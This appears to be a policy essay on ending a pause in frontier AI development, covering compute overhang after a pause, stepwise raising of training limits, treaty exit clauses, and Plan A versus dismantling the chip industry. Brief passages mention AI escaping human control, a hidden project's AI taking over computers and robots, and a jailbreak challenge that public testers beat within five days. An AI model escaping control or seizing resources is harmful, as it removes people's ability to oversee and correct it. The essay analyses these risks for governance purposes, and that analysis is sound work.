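The table compares effective compute at the end of a five-year pause with its level on the first day. Progress in methods is uncertain, so the table has one column for threefold yearly gains and one for 1.5-fold gains.

| What happens to the chips | Chips after five years | Effective compute, methods improving 3-fold a year | Effective compute, methods improving 1.5-fold a year |
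|---|---|---|---|
| Governments retire 20% a year | 0.33 times | 80 times | 2.5 times |
| The stock stays constant | 1 time | 243 times | 7.6 times |
| The stock doubles every two years | 5.7 times | 1,400 times | 43 times |
| The stock doubles every year | 32 times | 7,800 times | 243 times |

With a constant stock of chips, the whole increase in effective compute comes from better methods. If training runs grew at their recent rate, threefold annual gains in methods would raise effective compute 15-fold a year, so a 243-fold increase equals about two years of ordinary progress. With the slower gains in methods, the 7.6-fold increase equals about one year.

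Retiring 20% of the chips a year would remove about 27 million of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running and cut the jump to a third of its size. That offsets one year of threefold gains, or almost three years of 1.5-fold gains. The 20% rate is below the break-even rate in both columns.

The jump is far larger if chip production continues. If the stock of chips doubled every year, which is slower than the recent growth of about 2.5-fold a year, slow progress in methods would produce the same 243-fold jump as fast progress with a constant stock. A government that restricts research but lets the factories run may therefore gain very little.

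These figures describe what the chips could do in principle. By the usual rule that data and model size should grow together, a run with 32 times the physical computing needs nearly six times as much training data. Developers may not have that much. Many of the engineers who once ran large clusters will have found other work. Methods tested only in small runs may fail in big ones, so a careful company would spend months on runs of intermediate size. But the table also assumes that owners devote the same share of their chips to training as before. If they switched chips from serving customers to training, the jump would be bigger.

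AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a laboratory that stops and restarts would catch up to where it would have been, or just resume its old rate of progress from a lower level. The data, staff and experiments it missed during the pause are reasons to expect it to catch up only partly. But Gan points out that if computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory will have more of it at each later level of capability than it would have had without pausing.

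Catching up quickly after a pause isn't necessarily bad. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which nobody learns anything. The pause exposes the world to existing models for longer, but the laboratory then catches up quickly and spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. Total risk falls if the pause starts before month 12.8 of the simulated period of rapid progress and rises if it starts later. The result for early pauses assumes that doubling the speed of development only doubles the danger per month. It seems quite likely that the danger grows faster than that, since people need time to test one model before they can safely build the next. In that case, catching up quickly could add risk.

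### Raising the limits in steps

Governments can avoid a sudden jump by lifting the restrictions gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes raising the limit on the computing a training run may use in steps, each of which would depend on a "relaxation condition". A "termination condition" would end the agreement, though raising the limit far enough would have the same effect.

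The size and timing of the steps matter a lot because training methods may improve during the pause. Suppose the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP holds for five years while methods become three times as efficient each year. A run at the ceiling would then be equivalent to about 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP at today's efficiency, or half of Grok 4's training compute. Governments could double the ceiling without allowing models much beyond those that existed before the pause. But raising it straight to Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP would allow a run with 243 times Grok 4's effective compute.

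Instead, they could triple the ceiling at regular intervals and test the resulting models before each step. Six triplings would raise it from 10²⁴ operations to more than Grok 4's training run used. If the ceiling tripled every year and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, slower than ordinary progress. If the ceiling tripled every six months, effective compute would grow 27-fold a year, almost twice as fast as ordinary progress. A cautious release could therefore take longer than the pause.

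Owners could get stored chips back in batches, but equal batches would be a mistake if most of the stock is in storage. If 4 million chips are working and 36 million are stored, a first batch of 4 million doubles the working stock, while the last adds only 11%. If each batch instead added 50% to the working stock, all the chips would be back in six steps. In data centers divided into pods, technicians could join two pods of 128 chips, then four, and so on. Ten doublings would produce clusters of about 131,000 chips, and inspectors could check each doubling by looking at the cables.

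It would make sense to raise the training limits before returning many chips. If a new model turned out to be dangerous, governments could lower the limits again the same day. Taking chips back from companies that had already sold services running on them would be much harder.

Inspectors should stay until the release is complete, because every step has a limit to enforce. If they left earlier, their register of chips, which may have taken years to compile, would soon be out of date. Governments would then have to repeat the whole search for chips if the release went wrong and they wanted to pause again.

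### Deciding when to start

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that defines the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. They mostly set out how a country can leave. Finke rates several possible conditions for ending limits on AI by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell whether they are met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent.

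| Basis for easing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of all parties, with no condition set | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
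| One AI project shared by all countries | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is simple, but companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months getting their data, code and staff ready for a larger push. The jump on that date would then be close to the figures in the first table.

Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It tracks the danger best, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Finke describes a recent attempt to make an AI system resist misuse. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from it, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government relying on the first result would have raised the limit too soon.

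Finke therefore recommends deciding the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The option to end it is the weak point, because a failed negotiation could then release all the chips at once. Continuing the existing limits by default would be safer, though governments might be less willing to sign.

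### Four months' notice

Finke's plan would also let a country leave early by giving four months' notice and citing extraordinary events. Finke has in mind a case where a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data center for them. The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to train by the time the outsider's site opened. Four months is a cautious figure, because the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt should take 12 months. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

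The other members would have four and a half months' warning before a departing country with a million chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The country would not need to build a data center, and it could finish the run about 15 days after its notice expired. The warning is long enough for the other members to restart their own training, but probably too short for slow diplomacy or sanctions.

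Finke also assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent a buildup of chips elsewhere, and notes that large-scale monitoring might change this. With a good chip inventory, members should notice when an outsider acquires 100,000 chips, well before the building is finished. The agreement could then allow a longer notice period, such as the 12 months in the MIRI draft. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

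A notice period helps only if countries obey the limits until it ends. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, and after Japan gave notice in December 1934, the treaty remained in force until the end of 1936. This warning was valuable because countries had to build new battleships, which took time. An equivalent rule for AI would keep sealed chips sealed and fast links disconnected until the notice period ends.

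### How Plan A would restart training

The AI Futures Project's Plan A starts with a temporary stop to all new training. The group's proposal for the United States alone, *How to pace the US frontier*, also treats a simple pause as a stopgap. Companies might have to use all their computing power for inference until the government had rules under which training could resume.

In Plan A's scenario, training resumes in the early 2030s under a rising ceiling that the United States and China set together. According to *Introducing Plan A*, everyone in the world can use the resulting models. The two countries pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then work on how to make superintelligence safe.

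The second stop can continue indefinitely if the safety problems remain unsolved, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), in which Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, discusses the plan. The story's date of 2040 is therefore closer to a target than a deadline.

By the end of a pause, there would be an enormous amount of hardware to release. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that a runaway process of AI improving AI would go about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 could therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or about a day if it collapsed in 2040.

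The one-day figure is hard to believe. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some experiments take a week to give a result, however many chips are available. Compressing a year of research into a day would require avoiding nearly every such delay on the first attempt. Even so, a process ten times slower than Davidson's estimate would leave governments less than two weeks to respond.

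Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, which would remove the chips added since the deal began. Countries would also keep a reserve in cold storage that matched their pre-deal holdings, of which the United States would have 80% and China 8%. In theory, this would return every country to its position before the deal.

Davidson doubts that governments would go through with this. A country that destroyed its rival's data centers would expect to lose its own, and the rival might already have copied its best models and methods elsewhere. The country would also have to destroy factories and robots, or the rival could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, according to Davidson, this would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and a president who was unsure about the danger might well refuse.

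### Keep the chips or dismantle the industry?

Plan A includes a shutdown alternative called Plan S, which would halt AI development until there was strong agreement that it was safe to continue. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed going further and dismantling the industry. Governments would destroy a large part of the chips, the factories, the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the teams who know how to build them.

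The reader mainly argues that if the agreement failed with the industry gone, even countries going at full speed would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train frontier models again, and diplomats could use those years to revive the agreement. The reader also argues that governments are better at controlling physical objects than ideas, and doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

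One of Plan A's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A, or better, but worried that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could then become decisive. By 2040, for example, negotiations on a safe restart might still be dragging on, while the hidden project might have made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

The reader thought this unlikely. Governments frightened enough to blow up their own factories probably wouldn't start a secret project, and spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding one. The project's chips would mostly break after about five years, with no replacements. Even if the project succeeded, the new AI would have few computers or robots to take over, whereas it would have plenty under Plan A. The last point is good, but five years is probably too short a lifespan, since Google's older TPUs have lasted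 longer.

The two sides disagree more deeply about time. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going slowly is that the agreement falls apart before anyone has made use of it. START and its successor together lasted a few decades, far longer than the Iran deal. One Plan A author estimates a 35% to 40% chance that an AI agreement would collapse or seriously weaken within its first five years. If that happened after three years, researchers under Plan A would have had three years of help from better AI systems, while under a shutdown they would have had only the extra time.

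In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI as expecting that people who work with AI on the safety problem will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares still sees some value in trying Plan A, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The reader who wants to dismantle the industry is more hopeful about waiting, and thinks another century could bring the great powers as close as France and Germany are now.

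Keeping the chips also preserves the benefits people already get from AI, which helps keep some political support. Kokotajlo's interview suggests that even models frozen at today's level would change the world as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. However, the reader guessed that the stock market crash at the start of Plan A would be 30% to 50% as large as the crash from dismantling the industry, since investors couldn't be sure that the first pause would end. If so, Plan A would do less financial damage, but it would still face fierce opposition.

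A warning time of 10 to 20 years depends on destroying chip factories as well as chips. Chip companies probably sold about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so factories working at that rate could replace the entire running stock in about 16 months. The warning time also depends on research slowing down. A training run the size of Grok 4's now needs 40,000 chips for a year. If research cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 1.5 each year, an equivalent run would need only about 90 after 15 years, and a country could make that many long before it had rebuilt its chip industry.

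Davidson suggests a less drastic order, in which governments would first stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better methods. One drawback is that developers might turn to smaller models whose reasoning people can't read, while larger ones can reason in plain text. Better methods are also easier for secret projects to copy. But governments could allow more computing later if they needed it, whereas they would struggle to remove data centers that companies had already built and come to depend on.
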